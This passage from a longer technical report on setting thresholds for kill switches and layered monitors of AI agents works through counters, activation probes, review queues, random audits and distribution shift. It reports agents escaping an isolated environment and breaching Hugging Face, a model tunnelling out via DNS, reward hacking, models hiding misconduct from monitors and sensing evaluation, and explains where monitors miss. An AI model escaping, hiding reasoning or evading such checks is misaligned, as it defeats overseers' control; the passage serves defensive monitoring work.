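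ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a counter-based stop for business software. A rule in the software can start an agent whenever a record, such as a support ticket, meets certain conditions. A badly written rule may start the agent on the same ticket repeatedly, and the customer pays each time. The kill switch counts a day as a breach when the rule has fired at least five times on each of at least 25 records. After three such days in a row, it can switch the rule off.

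The automatic stop is off by default, and only warning emails go out until an administrator turns it on. A scheduled job checks the counts once a day, so a faulty rule can run for about three days. In that time the rule starts the agent at least 375 times, with no upper limit. A rule that fires four times a day on each of 10,000 records starts the agent 40,000 times a day without counting as a breach.

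These defaults detect repetition but don't limit the damage. That may be reasonable when the harm is a larger bill, because waiting three days avoids disabling a rule over one busy day. By the same calculation as before, a company that could tolerate 2,000 wasted runs would stay within its limit over those three days if the rule fired 500 times a day, but not if it fired 1,000 times. A daily check would be far too slow for an agent that can delete records.

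### Avoiding needless stops

A false stop loses at least the unfinished work, which the earlier invented example counted as equal to 50 approval requests. It can do more harm if other software depends on the agent, or if it interrupts a data transfer and leaves two databases incomplete. After many false stops, operators may also raise the threshold or turn the trigger off.

Reactor designers reduce false trips by requiring sensors to agree. In the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, the neutron trip used during start-up requires two of four sensors to pass the threshold. Suppose each sensor has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and a 1 percent chance of missing a real emergency, and their errors are independent. The two-of-four rule cuts the chance of a false trip to 0.06 percent and the chance of a miss to 0.0004 percent, because at least three sensors would have to miss the emergency at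 once. An AI operator could similarly compare the agent's log with the database's row count and the storage provider's records. Two counters that read the same log would add little, since they would usually fail together.

Stopping one part of the system first may make a full stop unnecessary. In the AP1000 reactor's accident analysis, the plant shuts off a system that adds water when the level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the coolant's pressure, reaches 63 percent of the measured range. The reactor trips only if the level reaches 76 percent. An operator could similarly remove the agent's permission to delete at 4,000 records, which would let it finish other work, and stop the whole agent at 6,500. ServiceNow's kill switch disables only the faulty rule and leaves the rest of the platform running.

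AWS's design isolates one agent and sends the processes that depend on it to a safe fallback. It first saves the agent's memory and pending operations for investigators, then revokes its credentials. Only ending the program isn't enough, because someone could restart it with the same permissions. AWS aims to complete the isolation within minutes, but the agent in the records example could delete 15,000 records in five minutes, which is too many. An operator with such a tight limit might revoke the permission to delete before saving anything, and accept the risk of losing some evidence.

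### Conditions for starting again

If a system restarts as soon as the stop condition no longer holds, it may switch on and off repeatedly. A thermostat avoids this by turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Operators can likewise use two thresholds for a quantity that falls gradually, such as the number of waiting requests. They might pause an agent when 1,000 requests are waiting and restart it when the number falls to 200.

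Setting a lower threshold for restarting than for stopping doesn't help when the stop itself resets the measurement. Suppose an operator pauses the agent whenever it deletes more than 40 records a second and restarts it when the rate drops below 10. The pause brings the rate to zero, so the agent restarts at once even if nobody has fixed the fault. With a 60-second response delay, each cycle could delete 3,000 records, and four cycles would exceed the limit of 10,000. Restarting has to depend on evidence that the cause is gone, such as a corrected instruction that someone has tested on a copy of the data.

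China's first-stage halt ended after 15 minutes whether or not anything had changed, and when trading resumed on 7 January, the market closed again almost immediately. ServiceNow requires someone to turn a disabled rule back on, but doing so resets the count to the first day. An uncorrected rule can then run for another three days.

A damage limit also has to apply across runs. If the deletion counter resets whenever the agent restarts, the agent can destroy up to 10,000 records in each run. The operator should keep the old count until someone has restored the lost records. AWS recommends requiring more than one person to authorise restarting an agent, although stopping it needs no approval.

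## Deployed monitoring: layered checks, reviewers and replayed incidents

A simple counter can enforce a cap on deletions or payments, but a monitor has to assess the content of an email to detect a leaked password. Running a capable language model over everything an agent does is expensive. Companies that run many agents therefore use layered monitors, in which a cheap check covers everything and passes suspicious cases to slower, more expensive checks. The last layer is usually a person.

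### Setting the thresholds together

Each layer has its own threshold, and an unsafe action reaches a person only if every layer escalates it. The recall of the whole chain is therefore the product of the layers' recalls, each measured on the cases that layer receives. If three layers each escalate 95 percent of the unsafe actions they receive, the chain catches only 86 percent. To catch 90 percent, each layer would have to escalate about 96.5 percent.

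The table uses the earlier invented case of 1,000,000 actions, 100 of them unsafe, and compares two thresholds for the first check. In both columns, a reviewer model passes on 90 percent of the unsafe actions it receives and 2 percent of the safe ones. An investigating agent then passes on 90 percent of the unsafe actions and 10 percent of the safe ones.

| Actions passed on by | Lenient first check | Strict first check |
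|---|---|---|
| First check | 95 unsafe, 49,995 safe | 70 unsafe, 9,999 safe |
| Reviewer model | 86 unsafe, 1,000 safe | 63 unsafe, 200 safe |
| Investigating agent, to a person | 77 unsafe, 100 safe | 57 unsafe, 20 safe |

The strict threshold cuts the reviewer model's workload by four-fifths, but the chain catches 20 fewer unsafe actions. The first check drops 30 of the 100 unsafe actions at this threshold, and, as in Claude Code's auto mode, the later layers can't recover them. The lenient threshold has a false-positive rate of 5 percent, which would be too high if every flag interrupted someone, but most false alarms here lead only to one call to the reviewer model.

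The cost rule from decision theory leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a further check costs *c* on average, the later layers catch a share *R* of unsafe actions, and catching one prevents damage *H*. Passing an action on is worthwhile when its probability of being unsafe is at least *c*/(*R* × *H*). If *c* is 0.1, *R* is 81 percent and *H* is 1,000, that threshold is 0.012 percent, barely above the base rate of 0.01 percent. The first check should then pass on almost anything that looks more suspicious than average. If the later layers caught only 20 percent of unsafe actions, passing one on would prevent less damage on average and the threshold would rise to 0.05 percent, so an operator needs to know the later layers' catch rate before setting the first threshold.

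The first check still has to filter out most traffic to be worth having. Suppose it uses 1 unit of computation per action, the reviewer model uses 1,000 and the investigating agent uses 20,000. The lenient chain then uses about 73 units per action on average. Without the first check, the other two layers would catch 81 unsafe actions instead of 77, but they would use about 19 times as much computation and send people 2,000 false alarms instead of 100.

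These figures treat the layers' errors as independent, which understates false alarms. A safe action that sets off the first check probably looks odd to the reviewer model too, so more than 2 percent of these false alarms will get past the reviewer. Shared errors reduce misses, however. If two layers would each catch 90 percent of all unsafe actions, both will catch 81 percent when their errors are independent and 90 percent when they miss exactly the same ones.

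The safest method is to run labelled cases through the whole chain and try combinations of thresholds. The operator keeps the combination that catches the most unsafe cases within the budget, then checks it on new cases, because the best of many combinations may have scored best partly by luck.

### Activation probes as a first check

A language model turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. An activation probe, such as the one that caught leaks in Raghav's experiment, reads those numbers instead of the text. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the standard way to build one. A developer collects labelled examples, records the activations at one stage of the model's processing and fits a logistic regression to them. The resulting score is

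score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *k*))

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of learned weights and *k* is a learned constant. The model has already calculated *h*, so the probe adds very little work. With 10,000 activations per token, it needs about 10,000 multiplications, while a model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 100 billion to process the same token. A variation called prompted probing spends more computation at the time of the check, using a prompt written for the monitoring task.

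Probes may also detect misbehaviour that an agent leaves out of its written reasoning. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) looked for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Its researchers compared average activations over simple invented code examples to find a pattern that accompanies cheating. They report that their probes caught cases missed by a language model reading the agent's reasoning, and that the probes generalised well beyond their training data.

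Goodfire sells tools for interpreting models, so it has a commercial interest in that result. Its tests also contained far more misbehaviour than most monitored systems would produce. Three open models cheated in 50 to 96 percent of runs on three common benchmarks, and the same probe would have much lower precision where cheating is rare.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, from January 2026, puts probes at the front of a layered system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system checks a user's request together with the model's reply and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. Anthropic reports that the system used one-fortieth of the computation of its baseline classifier and refused 0.05 percent of production traffic. Almost all of that traffic is harmless, so 0.05 percent is close to the false-positive rate, or about 500 needless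 refusals per million exchanges. The miss rate can't be measured from ordinary traffic, so Anthropic relied on people who tried to break the system, and they found it hard to do.

Google DeepMind published a similar design in the same month for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Its probes read only the user's input, using activations from a single stage in the middle of the model. Known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, succeeded more than 1 percent of the time against every method tested. An attacker who can keep trying would therefore probably succeed eventually.

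Both systems were built to guard against people who misuse a model, not against a model that has learned during training to keep its activations from triggering the probe.

### Setting a threshold by review capacity

AI companies often monitor their internal agents offline. A separate model reads transcripts after the agent has acted, and human reviewers judge the ones it flags and decide what to do. The number of cases these reviewers can handle may determine the threshold for flagging.

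Suppose three reviewers each have six hours a day and a case takes 20 minutes. Together they can review 54 cases a day. If the monitor scores 1,000,000 actions a day, the operator could set the threshold at the score that only 54 actions reach. In general, with *K* reviews available for *N* actions, the threshold is the 1 − *K*/*N* quantile of recent scores.

A threshold that produces an average of 54 alerts a day is too low, because nearly half of days would bring more than the reviewers could handle. If alerts arrive independently, the operator should aim for about 43 a day, which would overload the reviewers on roughly one day in 20. One incident can set off dozens of alerts at once, so reviewers need to take the most serious first instead of working through them in order of arrival.

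This rule needs no labels and no agreed costs, but it doesn't control the miss rate. If the agents' traffic doubles, the threshold has to rise to keep the workload at 43 cases, and the monitor will miss more unsafe actions. The reviewers' workload stays the same, so operators can't detect the problem from it and should keep a record of how the threshold moves.

The share of unsafe actions among the lowest-scoring cases that people already review shows whether hiring another reviewer would help. If 1 in 500 of those cases is unsafe, a fourth reviewer who handled 18 more cases a day would find at most about one more unsafe action a month, because the additional cases would have even lower scores.

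Snowflake, a cloud data company, reviewed 610 flagged sessions and confirmed 21 as real problems, a precision of 3.4 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 2.3 to 5.2 percent. At that rate, reviewers would have to read about 29 sessions to find one real problem, which would take almost ten hours at 20 minutes each. That may be worth the time for a stolen password but not for a badly formatted file. Because the review covered flagged sessions, it doesn't show what the monitor missed.

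OpenAI's human reviewers seem to have received a much smaller share of traffic in early 2026. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026), a second-hand account, reports about 1,000 alerts from tens of millions of agent runs, or fewer than 1 run in 10,000. The false-positive rate of the whole chain must therefore have been very low, but so few alerts could mean either that serious misbehaviour was rare or that the monitor missed much of it.

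### OpenAI's layered monitor

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July 2026, when its agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes the new system. The table is based on Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

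| Layer | What it examines | Where a suspicious case goes |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's internal activity | To the reviewer model, along with a random 5 percent of unflagged traffic |
| 1: reviewer model | Recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools | To an investigating agent |
| 2: investigating agents | The agent's whole history; they can also run code in isolation | To layer 3 for sensitive work, otherwise to a person |
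| 3: automated investigation | Network logs and other records from outside the conversation | To a person, if the evidence supports an alert |

OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as much as possible and accepted the false alarms. The reviewer model directly checks all traffic from the most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards, and from internal use of Codex. This traffic skips the probes, so they cannot filter out a case before the reviewer model sees it.

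OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models, although this varied substantially between workloads. The company has not published the chain's detection rates, so outsiders can't calculate its recall as in the invented example. It did report that reviewers built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two sister models, Terra and Luna, partly because OpenAI had optimised a monitoring prompt for Sol.

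The timing of the checks limits how quickly the system can respond. For the traffic that skips the probes, the reviewer model runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. If a turn lasts three hours with no summary, harm in the first minute can go unreviewed for nearly three hours, whatever the threshold. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

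When paging is on, a serious alert typically reaches the security and training teams within 15 minutes. Under the rule OpenAI announced in August, the teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing is therefore the default when the teams are unsure, which makes sense if a needless pause would do far less harm than a breach. Some critical alerts can also pause the work automatically. By late October, the company was developing a safeguard that would pause the work whenever nobody had dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

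False alarms still restrict who gets paged and when. Diario TI reports that only alerts from the most advanced training can page someone at any hour. Other traffic can trigger pages only during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex traffic. If working hours exclude weekends, an alert at 6 p.m. on Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. A more precise monitor could therefore shorten response times even if it raised alarms no sooner, because people would tolerate being paged at any hour.

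OpenAI also doesn't let its alarms affect a model's rewards during training. In earlier work, the company found that a model penalised for revealing misconduct in its reasoning could learn to hide the reasoning and continue the misconduct. A run that triggers the monitor therefore keeps its reward and stays in the training data. The monitoring runs separately from the training, so training doesn't have to wait for each investigation, but an action may finish before anyone has judged it.

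### Estimating misses with random checks

Reviewers who see only flagged cases can measure false alarms but not misses. Checking the random 5 percent of unflagged traffic helps them estimate misses. Because that sample covers about 1 in 20 unflagged cases, each miss found in it represents about 20 in the unflagged traffic.

If the check finds three unsafe cases, the best estimate is that the probes missed 60, with a 95 percent interval of about 12 to 175. The interval is wide because finding three is plausible when the expected number is anywhere from about 0.62 to 8.8, and that range is then multiplied by 20.

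The probes may have missed unsafe cases even if the reviewers' sample contains none. If the probes had missed 60, the chance that all 60 fell outside a 5 percent sample would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent. An operator who finds none in the sample can therefore conclude with about 95 percent confidence that the probes missed fewer than about 60.

Suppose the probes correctly flagged 95 unsafe cases and the sample turned up three more, which scale up to an estimated 60 misses. The estimated recall is 95/(95 + 60), or 61 percent, but the interval for the misses allows anything from about 35 to 89 percent. An operator couldn't tell from this sample whether the first threshold lets most unsafe cases through.

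Random checks are also a poor way to catch unsafe actions. In the earlier example, the lenient first check leaves about 950,000 actions unflagged, and five of those are unsafe. A 5 percent sample of them sends the reviewer model another 47,500 actions, nearly doubling its workload, and contains 0.25 unsafe actions on average. If the reviewer model and the investigating agent treat the sampled actions like any others, people also receive about 95 more false alarms. The sample is still worthwhile as a measurement, and the operator can combine several weeks of results to narrow the interval.

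Sampling some traffic more heavily can make the measurement more efficient. The operator might check half of the 50,000 actions that scored just below the threshold and 1 percent of the other 900,000. That takes 34,000 checks instead of 47,500. Each miss found near the threshold counts as two, and each miss found elsewhere counts as 100. This works well if most misses have scores close to the threshold. If the probes give some kind of attack a very low score, the estimate can vary widely, because the sample may contain no attacks of that kind and each one it does contain adds 100.

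The estimate also depends on how reliably the reviewer recognises unsafe cases. If the reviewer model recognises 90 percent of those it sees, three finds suggest 67 misses instead of 60. The estimate will omit any kind of misbehaviour the model never recognises, so people should also read some of the sampled cases.

OpenAI's sample measures only what the probes miss. Where traffic goes straight to the reviewer model, a random check would have to sample the cases the reviewer cleared. The tests OpenAI lists include audits of current internal traffic, recorded incidents, simulated attacks and attempts by testers to defeat the monitors.

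### Replaying an incident

Real incidents are too rare to give a useful estimate of a monitor's miss rate, but a good record of one incident can show when the monitor would have raised an alert. The operator runs the recorded actions through the current monitoring system in their original order and notes the time of the first alert. If the alert comes before the harm, the time between them is how long responders would have had to prevent it.

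The July incident began when agents running an internal research model got around the controls meant to keep a cybersecurity test off the internet. They later ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. In OpenAI's replay of the incident, its new monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents had actually breached Hugging Face's systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the company believes responders would have had time to intervene well before the agents reached outside services.

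The replay makes it plausible that the new system would detect this kind of escape. It can't show that the thresholds are well chosen, because a monitor that raised an alarm on every run would have done even better. To judge the thresholds, OpenAI would also have to run the same monitors with the same settings over ordinary traffic from those weeks and report how many alerts they raised, since reviewers may not look at a real warning for days if it arrives among 500 false ones.

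OpenAI also expanded the system after learning what had happened in July. Even if nobody tuned the monitors on the July transcripts, the incident shaped what they were designed to detect, so the replay is like testing a threshold on the cases used to choose it. No independent group has published a check of the result. Replaying incidents that did not influence the design would provide stronger evidence, but a handful of them would still leave the miss rate very uncertain.

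A replay can't show how the agents would have reacted to the monitor. If responders had closed one route to the internet, the agents might have looked for another. Responders in a replay also don't face the original conditions, such as a night shift or a queue of other alerts. Under the October paging rules, an alert from an evaluation would apparently reach someone only during working hours. The July incident started in an evaluation, and 30 hours of warning would not have been enough if the alert had arrived on a Friday evening.

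Newer models may also leave less evidence for a monitor to find. OpenAI says its advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used tests at the UK's AI Security Institute to track the properties that make agents possible to monitor, and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. A monitor that detects the July agents from their reasoning might therefore miss a later model doing the same thing.

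In a live case from September 2026, a model in a training run used DNS queries, which look up internet addresses, to reach the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning while it strengthened the isolation. The Tribune reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

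Here the monitor had to detect the escape in live traffic, and a person responded under real conditions. Earlier that month, The Next Web had observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had found their agents' breakouts through manual audits and outside researchers, never through automated detection. The September alert was therefore an improvement, but one detected escape is almost useless for measuring recall, because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed.

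### Where no monitor is running

OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not active in the evaluations where the July incident began, so no choice of threshold could have made them produce an alert. The company had concentrated them on internal use of its most advanced models and on its largest training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work.

The calculation therefore has to include coverage separately. If monitors cover 90 percent of unsafe actions and catch 80 percent of those, they catch 72 percent overall. Lowering every threshold to zero would raise that figure only to 90 percent. Coverage has to be measured as the share of unsafe actions monitored, not the share of traffic, because a company could monitor 99 percent of its traffic and still miss most unsafe actions if the other 1 percent contained its cybersecurity tests.

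monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators working inside an AI company test these as separate claims. One claim is that monitors run everywhere the company uses its agents internally. Another is that the monitors would detect an agent operating there without authorisation. Evaluators can check the first claim by comparing the list of running agents with the monitor's own records, which takes no labelled attacks and no judgement about what counts as suspicious.

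That check is worth repeating, because coverage can have gaps the company doesn't know about. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, tested OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks in July and August 2026. They examined the version that predated the expansion and found that it may have missed some traffic it should have covered. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the problems. The Tribune reported that by late October the company was monitoring all of its own use of Codex, and every evaluation and reinforcement learning run for models that match or exceed GPT-6 Astra.

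## Why a threshold set on one distribution may fail on another

When a company extends its monitors to new work, as OpenAI did in 2026, any threshold it carries over was set on different traffic. The guarantees from a calibration set depend on its cases being exchangeable with future ones. If the new cases differ systematically from the old ones (statisticians call this distribution shift), the trigger's actual error rates can be far from the ones the operator chose.

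### What each kind of shift does to the errors

Suppose a monitor's scores for safe actions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for unsafe actions follow the same curve around a mean of 3. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1 percent of safe actions and misses 25 percent of unsafe ones. The table keeps that threshold fixed while other things change. Before any change, the agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are unsafe.

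| Change | False-positive rate | Miss rate | False alarms | Unsafe actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 25% | 9,900 | 75 of 100 |
| Average safe score rises to 0.5 | 3.4% | 25% | 33,600 | 75 of 100 |
| Average safe score rises to 1 | 9.2% | 25% | 91,700 | 75 of 100 |
| Average unsafe score falls to 2 | 1.0% | 63% | 9,900 | 37 of 100 |
| Unsafe actions become ten times rarer | 1.0% | 25% | 9,900 | 7 or 8 of 10 |
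| A new rule makes 100 ordinary actions unsafe | 1.0% | 62% | 9,900 | 76 of 200 |
| A model update lowers every score by 0.5 | 0.2% | 43% | 2,300 | 57 of 100 |

When a company adds customers, tools or longer tasks, its safe traffic changes, and that change affects only the false-positive rate. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, but the test data it had published came only from Claude Code. Those figures can't show how often auto mode's check will block harmless actions in other kinds of work.

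An operator can bring the false-positive rate back to 1 percent by raising the threshold, but the monitor will then miss more unsafe actions. If the average safe score has risen to 1, the threshold must rise to 3.33, where the monitor misses 63 percent of unsafe actions.

Unsafe behaviour changes when attackers find a new method or agents start to fail in a new way. This affects only the miss rate, and the operator is unlikely to notice. In the example, the total number of alarms falls by 38, from 9,977 to 9,939, while chance alone would typically change it by about 100.

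A change in the base rate moves neither error rate, only precision and the cheapest threshold.

The definition of "unsafe" can also change while every score stays the same. Suppose a company bans a kind of upload it used to allow, and agents make 100 such uploads in a million actions. The monitor still scores them as ordinary actions and flags only one, so its miss rate rises from 25 to 62 percent on the day the ban starts.

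In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a monitor's definition of "unsafe" doesn't match the operator's. In each scenario, an agent requested the same operation, such as a refund, under four sets of evidence. Two sets permitted the operation and two didn't, for example because someone had withdrawn the permission. One monitor, Qwen3Guard, classifies harmful content, and a refund looks equally harmless whether or not anyone has authorised it. Qwen3Guard let through all 80 permitted requests and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones.

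Another model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged all 160 of those requests correctly. But it did worse on 767 permitted requests taken from public examples for two access-control systems, wrongly refusing 174 of them, or 23 percent. In one case, it refused an employee's request to view an expense claim she had submitted herself.

An update to the monitoring model can shift every score. If all scores fall by 0.5, the monitor still ranks actions as well as before, and lowering the threshold by 0.5 restores the original false positive and false negative rates. An update to the agent is harder to correct for, because it may change the agent's behavior as well as the scores. The update can also break an activation probe, because the probe was fitted to the old model's activations.

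People and models also react to the trigger. Attackers look for whatever it misses, which raises the miss rate. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode. However, the testers used attacks optimised against a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, so attackers who could practise on auto mode itself might do better. Jing and colleagues warn that users frustrated by repeated false refusals may switch a guardrail off, which leaves their work unmonitored. Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so unsafe cases collected in tests may not resemble those in real use.

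### Two very different results for auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of Claude Code's auto mode in April 2026. The test used 128 requests for routine maintenance: deleting old branches, cancelling old computing jobs, restarting faulty services and removing old stored data. Each request authorised certain targets, but the test environment also contained similar ones that the agent had to leave alone. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a stale job for ticket 4812 while the same queue held a shared job. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many targets they covered and how much damage a mistake could do.

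The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would have changed something. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions (a miss rate of 81.0 percent) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (a false-positive rate of 19.8 percent). In its own tests, Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent. Ji and colleagues say the two miss rates aren't directly comparable, and the gap has several causes besides the classifier's accuracy.

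One is coverage. Edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, and 93 of the 253 actions were edits of this kind.

| Actions | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| Checked by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

Coverage therefore explains about 11 points of the 64-point difference in miss rates. Coverage also lowers the measured false-positive rate, because nothing could have blocked the 42 safe edits.

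The test environment probably made such edits unusually common because it kept its lists of jobs and stored data in files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it edited the list instead. Edits accounted for 49 of the 78 misses in the stored-data tasks. Companies that keep live configuration in project files have the same gap, but others may hardly be affected. Wu and colleagues describe the same exemption in the version of Claude Code they used for their October 2026 paper.

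The tasks were also much harder to judge. Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions came from ordinary work in which an agent had gone too far, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately placed forbidden targets next to permitted ones. Without the results of earlier commands, the classifier may be unable to determine who owns a job. It was more likely to flag commands with many targets than to flag a command that deleted one wrong branch.

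Even within the test, the miss rate varied by task, from 53 percent for cancelling jobs to 93 percent for removing stored data. Tasks that involved removing stored data accounted for 84 of the 142 unsafe actions. Giving the four kinds of task equal weight would lower the overall miss rate to about 75 percent with no change to the classifier.

Labelling also made a difference, though probably a smaller one. Ji and colleagues fixed in advance which targets each request authorised, and a language model labelled every action against that list. Anthropic's test included only cases that somebody had refused or flagged. A person who checked 50 of the model's labels agreed with 44. At that rate, about 30 of the 253 labels would be open to dispute. Even if all 30 were safe actions wrongly counted as misses, the miss rate would still be 76 percent.

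None of this shows whether the classifier got better or worse between the two tests. Finding out would require running two versions on the same actions, as Anthropic and Apollo Research later did with synthetic attacks. Anthropic has changed the classifier since April. Its input now includes, for example, whether a project has unsaved changes before a command that could discard them. The 81 percent may therefore no longer hold even for the same 128 requests. Anthropic also warns against reading the 7 percent miss rate from the Apollo attacks as the rate on real traffic.

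### A hospital alarm with four different thresholds

Hospitals had the same problem with an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In 2018, the software company Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the area under the ROC curve in outside tests of this first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

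*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists three possible reasons for the poor results. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, although a doctor who prescribes them may already suspect an infection. Comparisons had relied on nonclinical labels for sepsis. The model may also have transferred badly to other hospitals' patients. Different definitions of sepsis, rather than different patients, may therefore explain part of the gap between Epic's results and the hospitals'.

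Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. For each system, they found the threshold at which the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
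| Area under the ROC curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss more than the intended 40 percent of cases. If Emory used Michigan's 14, it would raise more false alarms than necessary. The thresholds probably differ partly because each system had tuned its own copy of the model. Local tuning therefore doesn't remove the need for a local threshold, and may increase it.

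MetroHealth had the lowest false-positive rate but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If MetroHealth had had Oregon's sepsis rate and kept its own error rates, about half of its alarms would have been correct instead of a fifth.

The sepsis alarm also has a coverage gap. On Epic's advice, the study ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and it left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. Those patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the alarm could not have caught them, the threshold of 14 caught only about 42 percent of all cases there.

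The second version still outperformed the first at all four health systems. When set to detect 60 percent of cases, the first version had a precision of between 7 and 14 percent. But a hospital couldn't determine where to put its threshold from even the second version's areas under the curve, though they were good.

Activation probes have the same problem on unfamiliar data. Gao's probe for AgentDojo ranked cases well, but it raised nearly twice as many false alarms in the test as its threshold was meant to allow. When developers report that a probe generalises well, they may mean only that it still ranks new cases correctly. If a probe scores a document by its highest-scoring token, longer documents alone will raise its false-positive rate, just as longer sessions do for a monitor that checks every action.

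### Reusing old calibration cases

If only the mix of safe traffic has changed, the operator may be able to estimate the new false-positive rate without new labels. Suppose a calibration set has 900 safe coding actions and 100 safe database actions, and the trigger fires on five of each, for a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If database actions then grow to half of the safe traffic, the expected rate becomes half of 5/900 plus half of 5/100, or about 2.8 percent.

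Weighted conformal prediction builds this correction into the threshold. Each calibration case gets a weight *w*, which is how common its kind is in the new traffic divided by how common it was in the old. Here *w* is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for a coding action and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for a database action. The operator then uses the lowest threshold for which

(total weight of cases that trigger + *w* of the new case) / (total weight of all cases + *w* of the new case) ≤ α

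If every weight is 1, this is the earlier formula for conformal risk control. The operator needs only unlabelled records of the new traffic to calculate the weights.

The correction makes the calibration set less informative, because a few heavily weighted cases determine the threshold. By a standard measure (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares), the 1,000 cases are only as informative as about 360 equally weighted ones. The correction also assumes that database actions themselves haven't changed. If the agents start sending payments and the calibration set contains none, reweighting can't make up for the missing cases.

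Reweighting the unsafe cases works the same way in principle, but the operator has to know which kinds of misbehaviour have become more common, and records of ordinary traffic don't show that.

Operators can also correct calibrated probabilities for a new base rate, using the formula that Elkan proved, if they know what the new base rate is. It is possible to estimate it without labels from the share of actions that set off an alarm, *a*. With *f* for the false-positive rate and *m* for the miss rate, the base rate is

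*b* = (*a* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

Estimating the base rate from the alarm rate is nearly useless for rare harms. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a miss rate of 25 percent and 1 unsafe action in 10,000, the alarm rate is 1.0074 percent. If the false-positive rate rose unnoticed to 1.01 percent, the estimated base rate would more than double, although the real one hadn't changed.

Another approach is to set a separate threshold for each context, so that a change in the mix of work no longer matters. In the test by Ji and colleagues, auto mode's error rates differed too much between low-risk and high-risk settings for a single average to describe either. It blocked 9 percent of safe actions in low-risk settings, with a miss rate of 88 percent. In high-risk settings it blocked 35 percent of safe actions, with a miss rate of 75 percent.

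Setting a separate threshold for each context multiplies the data required. A 1 percent limit on false alarms at 95 percent confidence requires 299 safe cases for one context and 5,980 for 20. The same limit on misses would require another 5,980 unsafe cases. Agents may also move their work to wherever the check is weakest. In the stress test, they did this without intending to evade the check, by editing a file when a command wasn't available.

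### A threshold that moves with the errors

Adaptive conformal inference, which the statisticians Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, doesn't assume that future cases resemble past ones. It adjusts the threshold after every case. To control false alarms, the operator keeps a working limit *a_t*, which starts at the target rate α, and uses it to set the threshold in the usual way. After each safe case, the limit changes by this rule:

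*a*_(*t*+1) = *a_t* + γ(α − *e_t*)

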